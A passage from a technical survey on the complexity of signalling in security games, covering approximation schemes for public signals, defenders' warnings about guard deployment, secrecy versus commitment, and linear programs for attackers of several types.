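The derivation uses the matrix formula, which penalizes the attacker twice for striking a vulnerable node that the defender has protected. Dughmi's definition penalizes the attacker only once, which adds a term to the payoff that depends on both players' moves and the state, so the game is no longer strictly an extended security game. The proof still works because, for a fixed lottery $y$, the penalty for protecting $\theta$ and the extra term together equal $-\rho\sum x_i(1-y_i)$ over the protected nodes, and this sum also changes by at most $\rho d\,\delta$.

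The scale of the payoffs matters as well. So far, $\varepsilon$ has been an amount on a scale where a successful strike is worth 1. The attacker's payoffs run from $-2\rho$ to 1, so when $\rho$ exceeds 1/2, fitting them into the range from −1 to 1 means dividing by $2\rho$. This also divides the Lipschitz constant, which becomes $d/2$. For an error measured against the range of payoffs, the exponent is therefore

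$$\frac{d\,\min(\rho,\,1/2)}{\varepsilon}.$$

By this measure a PTAS exists if either $d$ or $\rho d$ is bounded.

Dughmi's two theorems fall on opposite sides of this line, although both set $\rho d=k/150$, where $k$ is the size of the hidden cliques. When $d=1$, the scaled Lipschitz constant is 1/2. A PTAS exists, and the planted clique conjecture rules out only an FPTAS. When $\rho=1$, the scaled constant is $k/300$, which grows with $k$, and the conjecture also rules out a PTAS.

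The gap between the algorithm and the hardness result is smaller than this comparison suggests. The stronger recovery procedure of Bhaskar and colleagues can rebuild a clique from a fragment of only about $1000\log n$ nodes. With $\rho=1$, Dughmi's reduction extracts sets of $d/2$ nodes, and at least one clique in 40 contains a fortieth of the nodes in some set. These fragments are large enough once $d$ reaches about $80{,}000\log n$, so a PTAS is ruled out for $d$ between that value and $k/150$. At the lower end of this range, the grid algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, as expected for a problem as hard as finding planted cliques. When $\rho=1$ and $d$ grows without bound but more slowly than $\log n$, neither the algorithm nor the reduction determines whether a PTAS exists.

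A better grid would not help much. If a belief gives weight to only $s$ nodes, a defender who protects the $d$ most likely ones catches $\theta$ with probability at least $d/s$, which lowers the attacker's payoff by at least $\rho d/s$. Keeping this loss below $\varepsilon$ requires $s$ to be at least $\rho d/\varepsilon$, which is already the algorithm's exponent. When $\rho=1$ and $s\le d$, the defender can protect every node that the belief gives weight to, so the attacker gets at most 0, whereas announcing the hidden cliques would give him 0.8.

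### Sampling from a posterior

The quasi-polynomial algorithm for explicit games comes from a more general method. *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (Cheng, Cheung and colleagues, 2015) defines mixture selection as the problem of choosing a belief $x$ to maximize $g(Px)$. Here $P$ is a table of numbers between −1 and 1 with one column for each state, and $g$ is a fixed function of the resulting list of averages.

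One example is an auctioneer who knows tomorrow's weather and is selling an umbrella. Each row of $P$ gives one bidder's value for the umbrella in each kind of weather. After a public forecast, the entries of $Px$ are the bidders' expected values. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the revenue $g$ is the second-largest entry.

The method depends on two properties of $g$:

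- It is $c$-Lipschitz if changing every entry by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $c\delta$.
- It is $\beta$-stable if the following holds for every $\alpha$. An adversary arbitrarily changes a random set of entries, and each entry has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of being in the set. The output then falls by at most $\alpha\beta$ on average. The adversary may correlate the changes in any way.

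The auctioneer's revenue is 1-Lipschitz. It is also 2-stable, because the random set contains neither of the top two bids with probability at least $1-2\alpha$.

Suppose that a scheme leads to the posterior $x$. Draw $s$ states at random from $x$, with repetition, and let $\tilde x$ be the belief that matches their frequencies in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, each entry of $P\tilde x$ is within $\delta$ of the true entry with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that

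$$s\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

The entries with error greater than $\delta$ behave like the adversary's random set and add at most $\alpha\beta$ to the expected loss. The others add at most $c\delta$, so the expected loss is at most $\alpha\beta+c\delta$. Limiting the auctioneer's loss to 0.1 takes about 3,500 samples, regardless of the number of bidders.

Sampling also solves a problem that Dughmi pointed out in 2014. Methods for finding good equilibria seemed able to identify single good signals, but it was unclear how to combine them into a scheme. The sampled beliefs average exactly to $x$, so the principal can replace one signal with a random choice among signals that lead to those beliefs. Doing this for every signal gives a valid scheme in which each posterior is the empirical distribution of $s$ draws. There are at most $M^s$ such posteriors, and a linear program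 finds the best combination.

For an auction, $s$ depends only on the accuracy, so the algorithm is a PTAS. In an explicit zero-sum game, the entries of $Px$ are the expected payoffs, and $g$ is the value of the game. Changing every payoff by $\delta$ changes the value by at most $\delta$, so the Lipschitz condition holds, but the value is not stable. For example, suppose the column player has $n$ moves, and the adversary picks one at random and sets all the payoffs for that move to −1. Each entry changes with probability $1/n$, but the value always falls to −1.

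The algorithm has to make it unlikely that even one payoff is badly wrong. With $n$ moves for each player, this means choosing $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon/n^2$, which raises the number of samples to order $\log(n/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. The running time becomes $M^{O(\log(n/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)}$, so the algorithm is a QPTAS. The theorem is of little practical use. With 1,000 states, 1,000 moves for each player and an accuracy of 0.1, the algorithm would need roughly 14,600 samples, and the linear program would have to include more than $10^{1600}$ distinct beliefs.

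The hard game of Bhaskar and colleagues exploits this lack of stability. Its random columns make any belief concentrated on at most $100{,}000\log n$ nodes worth less than zero to the row player, so a sampling algorithm must draw more states than that. Rubinstein proved a matching lower bound under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The ETH is false, but the slightly weaker bound that follows from Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 still implies that no other approach can eliminate the logarithm in the exponent.

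Cheng and colleagues prove that neither stability nor the Lipschitz property alone is enough for a PTAS in general. The fraction of entries in the list that are non-negative is stable but not Lipschitz, and approximating its maximum to within any fixed error would mean solving an NP-hard problem about independent sets. A PTAS for a particular function that is Lipschitz but not stable would detect planted cliques. Even functions with both properties have no FPTAS in general unless P equals NP.

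The values of extended security games are not stable either, but their PTAS avoids this obstacle. Its grid argument has to preserve only the penalties, rather than nearly every entry of $Px$ as in the sampling argument, because the links enter linearly once the attacker's lottery is fixed.

### A principal who helps the defender

If the principal wants to lower the attacker's payoff, the links and the penalties swap roles. For a fixed coverage $z$, the penalty $\rho\,z^{\top}x$ is linear in the belief, so sampling preserves its average exactly. The attacker chooses his target after the signal, so the sampled belief must also preserve each node's probability of having a link to $\theta$. There are only $n$ such probabilities, and sampling on the order of $\log(n/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ states keeps all of them within $\varepsilon/2$ of their original values with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$.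 If the sample fails to do this, the loss is at most 1.

A QPTAS therefore approximates the defender's best public scheme for every $\rho$ and $d$, even when the game is too large to write out. This includes values of $d$ for which sparse beliefs are worthless to the attacker. The defender's PTAS for networks with at most $k$ links per node also works for every $\rho$ and $d$, because its exponent is about $k/\varepsilon$. With these methods, at least, a vendor who wants to protect customers has better guarantees than a principal who wants to help the attacker.

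### When the players' moves matter

Some principals care about what the players do and not only about the players' payoffs, so their objective can jump when beliefs change slightly. In the prosecutor's example, the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. Suppose the prosecutor's signal leads to a belief of exactly 1/2, and an algorithm replaces that belief with the share of guilty defendants in a random sample of 100. The sampled share is at least 1/2 only 54% of the time, so almost half the convictions disappear. If the judge were willing to convict at 40%, the sample would lead to a conviction 98% of the time.

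Cheng and colleagues allow for this with a bi-criteria guarantee. The principal's payoff may fall short by $\varepsilon$ of the best that any scheme achieves when the players follow an exact equilibrium, and each player may fall short of a best reply by $\varepsilon$. The algorithm covers any fixed number of players and runs in quasi-polynomial time. It relies on a 2003 result by Lipton and others that every equilibrium has an approximate version in which each player chooses with equal probability from a short list of moves. The length of the list grows only with $\log n$, so the algorithm can search all such approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time.

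The algorithm also assumes that the players settle on the approximate equilibrium that is best for the principal. A defender who designs warnings this way relies on attackers to resolve near-ties in her favour. This assumption is unnecessary when the principal cares only about one player's payoff in a zero-sum game. Every approximate equilibrium then gives that player nearly the same payoff, so the guarantee holds for exact equilibria.

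Later work on related models found the same pattern. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) considers a principal who sends one public signal to many receivers, each of whose payoffs depends only on the state and his own action. The paper gives a bi-criteria QPTAS for objectives where good tie-breaking is easy to compute, and shows that a polynomial-time version is unlikely even if each receiver has only two actions. In security games, attackers and defenders affect one another's payoffs, so these results do not transfer directly.

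Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study a single receiver who may choose any action close to the best. They prove that the general problem has no exact polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but give a QPTAS for it and exact polynomial-time algorithms for cases with few states or few actions. Because it has one receiver, this model is closer to a warning that only an attacker reads.

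### The bounds side by side

The table covers public signals in zero-sum games. In the network rows, the principal serves the attacker, and $\varepsilon$ is measured on a scale where a successful strike is worth 1. $N$ is the size of an explicit game.

| Game | Guarantee | Best algorithm | Lower bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, $\rho d$ bounded | Exact or FPTAS | None in polynomial time | Excluded, even for $d=1$ | P ≠ NP |
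| Network, $\rho d$ bounded | PTAS or QPTAS | About $n^{\rho d/\varepsilon}$ | None | None |
| Network, $\rho=1$, $d$ from about $80{,}000\log n$ to $k/150$ | Exact, FPTAS or PTAS | None in polynomial time | Excluded | Planted clique conjecture |
| Network, same $\rho$ and $d$ | QPTAS | About $n^{d/\varepsilon}$, quasi-polynomial only if $d$ is at most a power of $\log n$ | None | None |
| Explicit zero-sum | Exact or FPTAS | None in polynomial time | Excluded | P ≠ NP |
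| Explicit zero-sum | PTAS | None in polynomial time | Excluded | Planted clique conjecture, or the Satisfiability Hypothesis in place of Rubinstein's ETH |
| Explicit zero-sum | QPTAS | $M^{O(\log(n/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)}$ | No algorithm in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c>0$, at some fixed error | Satisfiability Hypothesis, in place of Rubinstein's ETH |

The first two rows are consistent because the NP-hardness proof concerns payoff differences of only about $1/n^8$. At any fixed accuracy, the tiny penalty in those instances hardly matters, so the principal can name the vulnerable node, since the attacker can strike one of its neighbours and lose almost nothing.

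## Signals about the defender's own deployment: when they help

So far, the informed party's private information has been about features of the network that no player chose. A defender also knows where her guards are today, while an attacker who has watched her knows only the probability that each target is guarded. She can exploit this difference by posting warnings, some of them false. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) modelled such warnings in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*.

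The defender announces her coverage in advance, along with a signalling scheme for each target. Every day she draws a deployment and, for each target, a signal that depends on whether the target has a guard. The attacker knows the coverage and the schemes but not the day's draws. In the first stage he picks a target and goes there. In the second he sees that target's signal and either attacks or withdraws. If he withdraws, both players get 0. Two signals per target are enough, because the defender can merge any signals that lead the attacker to the same decision.

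### A warning that is usually false

Suppose the defender guards a target with probability 0.3. The attacker gets −3 if he attacks and meets a guard, and 2 if he attacks and does not. The defender loses 4 if he attacks the target while it is unguarded, and nothing otherwise. Without signals, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.5, so he always attacks, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.7 × (−4) = −2.8.

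Now suppose she posts a warning whenever the guard is there, and with probability 9/14 when he is not.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard present** | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **No guard** | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| **Total** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The warnings deter the attacker even though only 40% of them are true. Attacking after a warning has an expected payoff of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0, so the attacker is indifferent and, by the usual convention on ties, withdraws. If he sees no warning, he knows that the target is unguarded and attacks. The probability of an attack therefore falls from 1 to 0.25, and the defender's expected payoff rises to 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

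The defender gains only if some of her warnings are false. If she warned only when the guard was present, the attacker would strike on every unguarded day. She would still get −2.8, and he would get 1.4 instead of 0.5. Under the best scheme he gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the same as without signals. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues prove that an optimal scheme always leaves the attacker's expected payoff at each target unchanged, so the warnings give him no reason to switch targets.

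The paper's example concerns air marshals, with all flights equally valuable. With 99 marshals on 200 flights, each flight has coverage of 0.495. The attacker gets 1 on an unguarded flight and −1 on a guarded one, so his expected payoff from an attack is 0.01 and he attacks. The defender loses 2 if the flight is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded, so her expected payoff is −0.515. One more marshal would deter the attacker completely, giving her a payoff of 0. If captains instead announce a marshal on every guarded flight and on most of the others, the attacker strikes only 1% of the time and the defender's payoff is −0.02, nearly as good as with the extra marshal.

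Xu applies the same idea to metro stations in Los Angeles that have no ticket barriers. In a stylized version, 10 inspectors cover 50 stations, so each station has coverage of 0.2. A passenger gains 2 from a free ride and loses 6 if caught, while the authorities gain 2 from catching an evader and lose 2 from missing one. Without signs, every passenger evades the fare and the authorities get −1.2 per passenger. With "inspection in progress" signs at every inspected station and at just under three quarters of the others, they get about −0.4. The two stages fit this case well because a passenger reads the sign after arriving at the station and will not usually travel to another one to save a fare.

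### The conditions for a strict gain

Let $z$ be the coverage of a target, $D_c$ and $D_u$ the defender's payoffs from an attack on it when it is covered and uncovered, and $A_c$ and $A_u$ the attacker's. The model assumes that $D_c>D_u$ and $A_c<0<A_u$. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues prove that signals at this target strictly raise the defender's payoff if and only if

$$\bigl[zA_c+(1-z)A_u\bigr]\,\bigl(D_cA_u-A_cD_u\bigr)<0.$$

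The first factor is the attacker's expected payoff from an attack when there are no signals. The attacker breaks even when he believes that the target is covered with probability $A_u/(A_u-A_c)$, which is 0.4 in the worked example. The second factor has the same sign as the defender's expected payoff from an attack at that belief. A strict gain is therefore possible only in two situations.

In the first, the attacker would attack without signals, but the defender would lose by an attack at his break-even belief. She then uses warnings to deter him, as in all the examples so far. She gains

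$$\frac{z}{A_u}\,(A_cD_u-D_cA_u),$$

which is 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 in the worked example, the difference between −2.8 and −1. This case arises when a successful attack costs the defender more than it gives the attacker, or when catching him is worth less to her than it costs him. The fare evader's fine is of the second kind.

In the other situation the attacker would stay away, but the defender wants to entice him because she would profit from an attack at his break-even belief. Suppose she gets 2 from catching an attacker and −1 from missing one, while he gets −1 if caught and 1 if missed. With coverage of 0.6 he stays away and both get 0. She can reveal the guard on a third of the guarded days and say nothing otherwise. Silence then occurs with probability 0.8 and leaves him with even odds, so he is indifferent and, by the same convention on ties, attacks. She gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Openly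 displaying some guards makes the other days look safer to him. A decoy target such as a honeypot, a fake computer system set up to attract intruders, could have payoffs of this kind, because the defender loses little if the attack succeeds.

Without signals, more coverage can lower the defender's payoff. In the same game, she gets a payoff of 0.2 with coverage of 0.4 but 0 with coverage of 0.6. With optimal signals, her payoff at a target never falls as its coverage rises. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues use this fact to compute the best coverage and signals together by linear programming.

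The defender's best coverage may change once signals are available. Xu gives a game with four targets in which her best plan without signals leads the attacker to a target where she loses 1/4 on average. The two players' payoffs at that target are exactly opposed, so signals there don't help her. With signals available, she moves guards towards that target and away from another, which the attacker now chooses. She would lose 3/8 on average there without warnings, but warnings reduce the loss to 1/8.

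### Why the gain disappears in zero-sum games

In the earlier example with coverage 0.3, the warnings no longer help the defender if she loses exactly what the attacker gains. She now gets 3 when the guard catches him and −2 when he succeeds. Without signals, her payoff is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5. With the warnings, he attacks only on the quarter of days when he knows the target is unguarded, and her payoff is 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. The warnings still prevent three attacks in four, but those attacks would have had an average payoff of zero for the attacker, and therefore for her as well.

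The concave envelope shows why no other scheme would do better. Let $c$ be the attacker's belief that the target has a guard. In the original version, the defender's payoff is $-4(1-c)$ when $c$ is below 0.4, where he attacks, and jumps to 0 at $c=0.4$, where it stays for higher $c$. The straight line from −4 at $c=0$ to 0 at $c=0.4$ lies above this curve and gives −1 at the prior of 0.3. In the zero-sum version, her payoff is $5c-2$ up to $c=0.4$ and 0 above it. This payoff has no jump and is already concave, so sending no signal is optimal.

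Signalling also doesn't help the defender in any zero-sum game where the signal concerns her own moves. Better information about those moves can only help the attacker, and she loses whatever he gains. Xu, Freeman and colleagues extend this result to attackers with private types in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. Even if the defender can send each type a separate signal, she gains nothing when the game is zero-sum.

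The network security game is also zero-sum, but its public signals can favour either player because they reach both players and concern the vulnerable node, which the defender doesn't know. In the network of two cliques, naming the node lowers the attacker's value from 1/8 to 0 because the defender can move her protection to it. A signal about her own deployment gives her no new information, so only the attacker can adjust.

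### Signals that arrive before the attacker chooses

Whether signalling helps the defender depends on the order of moves as well as the payoffs. In a one-stage game, the attacker sees the signal and then chooses among all the targets. A signal that both players see cannot help the defender in such a game, even if the payoffs are far from zero-sum. Conitzer gives a short proof, which also covers defenders whose actions the attacker can only partly observe. After each signal, the attacker forms a probability distribution over the defender's deployments and responds to it. The defender could have committed to that distribution from the start and sent no signal. Her payoff with signals is an average of her payoffs from these distributions, so at least one of them does as well on its own.

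Xu, Freeman and colleagues point out that the argument still holds when the attacker has several possible types, as long as all types receive the same signal. In a one-stage game, the defender can benefit only by sending different signals to different types. The argument also depends on there being only two players. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) note in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* that the best plans with and without signals can differ when there are three or more players.

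The proof does not apply to the two-stage game because the attacker has already picked his target. It also does not apply to a state of nature, because a principal cannot replace the prior with a more favorable posterior.

The defender's gain from signalling depends heavily on the attacker choosing his target before he sees any signs. Suppose there are ten copies of the worked target, and she places three guards at random and draws each false warning independently. An attacker who sees only the sign at his own target behaves as before. If he can look at all ten signs before choosing, then on about 95% of days he finds at least one target without a warning, and that target is certainly unguarded. On the remaining days every target carries a warning, so he learns nothing from the signs and attacks anyway because coverage is still 0.3. The defender's payoff falls to about −3.9, which is worse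 than the −2.8 she would get with no signs at all. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues leave the design of signals for an attacker who watches several targets at once as an open problem. Any agency that published its warnings online would face this problem in practice.

### Would attackers know the scheme?

Like the prosecutor, the defender has a reason to cheat. If attackers kept believing her, she could warn every day and get 0 instead of −1.

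The usual argument that the defender will keep to the scheme, which Xu, Freeman and colleagues also use, is that she has a reputation to protect. Once attackers stop believing her, her payoff returns to −2.8. Suppose one attacker comes each day and attackers take 100 days to notice the extra warnings. Cheating gains her 1 a day until then and loses her 1.8 a day afterwards, so it benefits her overall only if the contest has more than about a 1% chance of ending on any given day. A permanent transit authority would therefore keep to its scheme, but the organizers of a two-week event might not.

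A figure of 100 days is plausible for this example if attackers have good information. They must distinguish warnings that are true 40% of the time from warnings that are true 30% of the time, and that gap reaches two standard errors after roughly 100 warned days. But they also need to find out whether a guard was there on each of those days, because how often the sign appears doesn't show how often it is true. A defender could post the sign on 75% of days, as promised, and leave it off only when a guard was waiting, which attackers would discover only by encountering the guard.

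Xu argues that attackers can learn what each signal implies by interacting with the system, especially where penalties are limited, as in wildlife protection. This is reasonable for fare evaders and some poachers, who can try repeatedly and share what they learn. It is much less reasonable for a terrorist who will strike once and has no earlier attempts to learn from.

In Conitzer's analysis of partly observable commitments, how much the defender loses when attackers cannot tell her actions apart varies widely between games. In some games, deliberately constructed to be extreme, a defender with full commitment can get almost the maximum payoff of 1, but gets almost nothing if any two of her actions look the same to the attacker. Her best plan requires her to use every action, including inferior ones. If the attacker cannot tell an inferior action from a better one, he expects her never to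 use it, so the plan fails. In games that Conitzer generated at random, the defender got most of the benefit of commitment even when attackers could distinguish just two groups of actions.

Automation, like reputation, can make a defender's promise credible. Xu describes drones that patrol for poachers and signal whether a ranger is nearby. Once the signalling rule is in the drones' software, the operator cannot easily depart from it on a given day. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, make a similar case for laws and automated systems in international crises. In their model, the defender commits to a rule for signalling her willingness to fight before she knows how willing she will be. Because the rule fixes what a signal means, even the least burdensome visible action is enough, whereas without the commitment a signal would have to be burdensome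 enough to discourage bluffing. A cheap warning sign about the location of guards depends on the same mechanism, although the paper is about resolve. Attackers still have to find out what the automated rule is.

The defender can reduce her exposure to these problems by giving fewer false warnings. The scheme in the worked example leaves a warned attacker exactly indifferent between attacking and withdrawing, so he would ignore every warning if he valued success at 2.1 instead of 2. If she gave false warnings on only half of the unguarded days, 46% of her warnings would be true, and he would withdraw as long as he valued success at less than about 2.6. Her payoff would be −1.4, which is worse than the −1 under the original scheme but still half the loss she would take without signals. If attackers ignored the signals altogether, she would get the same −2.8 as without them, provided she had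 not rearranged her guards to suit the signals. In Xu's game with four targets, she had rearranged them, and she would lose at least 3/8 on average if attackers ignored the warnings, compared with 1/4 under the old plan.

### Keeping the deployment secret

Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, object that models of warnings assume unlimited surveillance gives the attacker full access to the defender's plan. They consider this unrealistic where defenders can hide resources. Police forces, for example, use plainclothes officers and unmarked cars, and an attacker may not know how many there are.

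In one example, a police station protects three districts. The first two are worth 12 each to an attacker and the third is worth 2. A patrol in a district reduces the attacker's gain there to 0, and the game is zero-sum. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the others.

Suppose the station reveals the number of patrols and commits to a coverage plan for each case. With one patrol, it covers each of the two valuable districts with probability 1/2 and loses 6 on average. With two patrols, it covers each of those districts with probability 7/8 and the third with probability 1/4, so the attacker expects 1.5 from attacking any of the three.

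Suppose instead that the station always shows one patrol and disguises the other when it has two. On days with two patrols, it guards both valuable districts fully. The attacker always sees one patrol, so he cannot tell which kind of day it is. He expects 12 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0) = 3 from either valuable district, more than the 2 available in the third, so he attacks one of them. The station still loses 6 on days with one patrol, but its loss on days with two falls from 1.5 under open commitment to 0.

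The comparison is slightly unfair to commitment because the open plan discloses both the long-run rule and the day's number of patrols. A station that committed to the rule "half and half with one patrol, both valuable districts with two" but kept the daily number secret would get the same payoffs as under secrecy. More generally, a defender who can commit to her whole policy, including what she hides, can always copy the secret equilibrium. The station in the example gains by concealing the number. Guo and colleagues would reply that attackers cannot observe such a policy, but their equilibrium also requires the attacker to know how often the station disguises a patrol, which he has to infer by reasoning about the police, without any record to check it against.

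Open commitment does better than secrecy when the two sides' interests are less opposed. For example, if catching an attacker in the third district is worth 8 to the police, a station with two patrols can gain by announcing the same coverage as before. The attacker is indifferent and goes to the third district, where the police expect 1/4 × 8 − 3/4 × 2 = 0.5, compared with the 0 they still get from secrecy.

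Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, secrecy is at least as good for the defender as open commitment, however many resources she has. In games that are not zero-sum, they prove that if the possible numbers of resources are similar enough, some secret equilibrium is no better for her than open commitment. They also generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight resources, using a parameter that varied the payoffs from independently drawn at 0 to exactly opposed at 1. Secrecy gave the defender a higher average payoff when the parameter was above roughly 0.93, and open commitment did better below that. The exact threshold depends on how they drew the payoffs, but the result suggests that even a modest common interest can make openness worthwhile.

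Guo and colleagues regard most security problems as close to zero-sum, and give this as a reason why real police forces use both secrecy and visible patrols. Warnings about deployments help little in such games, since they work only by preventing or provoking attacks that the two players value differently. Hiding how a system works is different from hiding where the guards are. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* proves that, when there are enough potential hackers, malicious ones are more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones, because well-meaning hackers have less to gain from the extra effort of examining a closed system.

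## Computing signals when the attacker or the defender has several types

A warning that deters one attacker may fail to deter another who gains more from a successful strike. A defender who may face either must fix her coverage before she knows which one will come, and finding her best plan can be much harder than against a single known attacker.

### Commitment without signals

When the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, she can find her best mixed strategy by solving $n$ linear programs, one for each of the attacker's actions. Each program finds her best strategy among those that make that action his best reply, and she keeps the best of the $n$ results. When the attacker has $K$ possible types, each program has to fix a best reply for every type, so this method needs one program for each of the $n^K$ combinations of replies. With ten types and five actions each, that is almost 10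 million linear programs.

In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard. Xu, Freeman and colleagues also cite a later result by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any non-trivial fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) still starts from the 2006 hardness result. The difficulty comes from the number of types, $K$. If $K$ is fixed at two or three, $n^K$ is polynomial in $n$ and the defender can try every combination.

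### A separate signal for each type

In the model of Xu, Freeman and colleagues, the defender commits to a signalling scheme as well as a mixed strategy. She first draws an action from the mixed strategy. When the attacker arrives, she sees his type and sends him a signal that depends on both his type and her action. She learns his type too late to change her action, so it can affect only the signal.

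The defender doesn't always have to identify the attacker to send each type a different signal. On a rail network, a fare evader's type might be the station where he boards, so a sign at each station reaches only one type. In airport patrols the types might be terrorists and ordinary rule-breakers, and in wildlife protection they might be poachers who hunt different species. Those types are harder to address separately.

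Let $x_i$ be the probability that the defender plays action $i$, and let $\lambda_\theta$ be the probability of attacker type $\theta$. When she plays $i$ and a type-$\theta$ attacker plays $j$, she gets $a^\theta_{ij}$ and he gets $b^\theta_{ij}$. The main unknowns are the numbers $p^\theta_{ij}$, each of which is the probability that she plays $i$ and recommends action $j$, given that the attacker has type $\theta$. The best policy solves

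$$\max\ \sum_\theta \lambda_\theta\sum_{i,j}p^\theta_{ij}\,a^\theta_{ij}$$

subject to

$$\sum_j p^\theta_{ij}=x_i\ \text{ for all } i,\theta,\qquad \sum_i p^\theta_{ij}\,b^\theta_{ij}\ \ge\ \sum_i p^\theta_{ij}\,b^\theta_{ij'}\ \text{ for all } \theta,j,j',$$

with all the probabilities non-negative and $\sum_i x_i=1$.

The first set of constraints ensures that every type faces the same mixed strategy, since the defender draws her action before she knows the type. The second set, the obedience constraints, ensures that following the recommendation $j$ is optimal for an attacker who has updated his belief about the defender's action after hearing it. Recommendations are the only signals she needs, because she can merge any two signals that lead a type to the same action.

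This program is linear and has only $Kmn+m$ unknowns when the defender has $m$ actions. With ten types and five actions on each side, that is one program with 255 unknowns, compared with almost 10 million programs without signals. Adding signals therefore turns an NP-hard problem into one solvable in polynomial time.

The reason is that using a separate signalling scheme for each attacker type makes the defender's objective concave. Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the defender's payoff when a type-$\theta$ attacker best responds to the belief $x$ about her action. Without signals, she maximizes the weighted average of the functions $g_\theta$. Each $g_\theta$ can jump where the type-$\theta$ attacker changes his reply, so the average can have very many local maxima. With separate schemes, she can split $x$ differently for each type, which replaces every $g_\theta$ with its concave envelope. An average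 of concave functions is concave, so every local maximum is global.

This works only because the signals differ between types. A signal common to all types does not benefit the defender in a one-stage game, so the problem remains as hard as before.

Xu, Freeman and colleagues attribute the easier computation to the correlation that the signal creates between the attacker's action and the defender's. They compare it with the difference between Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute even for two players, and correlated equilibria, which are easy to compute in many games. The known algorithm for signalling in games with many players does not readily yield their theorem, because treating each type as a separate player produces a payoff table that grows exponentially with the number of types.

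### An example with two types

In the example, a leading firm has one research team, which it can assign to product 1 or product 2 or send on vacation. A start-up specializes in product 1 with probability 0.55 and in product 2 with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. The start-up earns 0 if it stays out of the market. If it enters, it loses 1 when the firm's team is working on the same product. Otherwise it gains 2 if it specializes in product 1 and 1 if it specializes in product 2. The firm gets 1 if the start-up stays out and 0 if it enters. In security terms, the firm is a defender with one guard and two targets, and each type of start-up is an attacker who wants only one of the targets.

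Without signals, a product-1 start-up stays out only if the team works on product 1 with probability at least 2/3, and a product-2 start-up stays out only if the team works on product 2 with probability at least 1/2. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the firm can deter only one kind. It deters the more common kind and gets 0.55.

Now suppose the firm can see which kind of start-up it faces, but only after assigning the team. It assigns the team to either product with probability 1/2. That is just enough to deter a product-2 start-up, so the firm tells that start-up nothing. The firm tells a product-1 start-up to stay out whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when the team is on product 2. After this message, the start-up believes the team is on product 1 with probability 2/3, so it stays out. The start-up hears the message three quarters of the time, and otherwise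 learns that the team is on product 2 and enters.

Xu, Freeman and colleagues put the firm's payoff at 0.875, which would be correct if the two kinds of start-up were equally common. With the stated probabilities, the payoff is 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.8625, the figure that Li and Zhu (2022) give for the same example in *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*. No other policy does better. By the envelopes, if the team works on product 1 with probability $x_1$ and on product 2 with probability $x_2$, the firm can deter the two kinds with probabilities of at most $\min(1,\tfrac32x_1)$ and $\min(1,2x_2)$, and the weighted average of these is largest when $x_1=x_2=1/2$.

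### Getting attackers to reveal their type

A firm that cannot see the start-up's specialty could ask, but under this policy a product-2 start-up would lie. If the start-up answers honestly, it learns nothing and earns 0. If it claims to work on product 1, it receives the more informative messages and earns 1/4 on average. It enters when told "stay out", because it infers that the team is probably on product 1, and stays out when told "enter". The firm's payoff falls to 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 × 1/4 = 0.525, less than it would get without signals.

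To prevent this, Xu, Freeman and colleagues add a truth-telling constraint for every pair of types $\theta$ and $\beta$:

$$\sum_j\sum_i p^\theta_{ij}\,b^\theta_{ij}\ \ge\ \sum_j\max_{j'}\sum_i p^\beta_{ij}\,b^\theta_{ij'}.$$

The left side is the expected payoff of a type-$\theta$ attacker who reports his type honestly and follows the recommendations. The right side is his expected payoff if he reports $\beta$, receives the signals meant for that type, and then chooses the action that is best for him after each one. The right side contains a maximum because an attacker who misreports his type need not follow the recommendations.

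The maximum is not linear, but the standard method is to replace each maximum with a new unknown. Each unknown must be at least as large as each of the $n$ candidates, and together the unknowns must add up to no more than the left side. Ten types with five actions each need 450 extra unknowns, so the problem is still easy to solve. Recommendations are also still enough, because merging signals gives a liar less information and so cannot make lying more attractive.

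In the market example, the best truthful policy sends the team on vacation one day in 11. The table shows how many days in 11 the firm gives each recommendation.

| Team's assignment | Start-up reports product 1 | Start-up reports product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product 1 (6 days) | Stay out 6 | Stay out 4, enter 2 |
| Product 2 (4 days) | Stay out 3, enter 1 | Stay out 4 |
| Vacation (1 day) | Enter 1 | Enter 1 |

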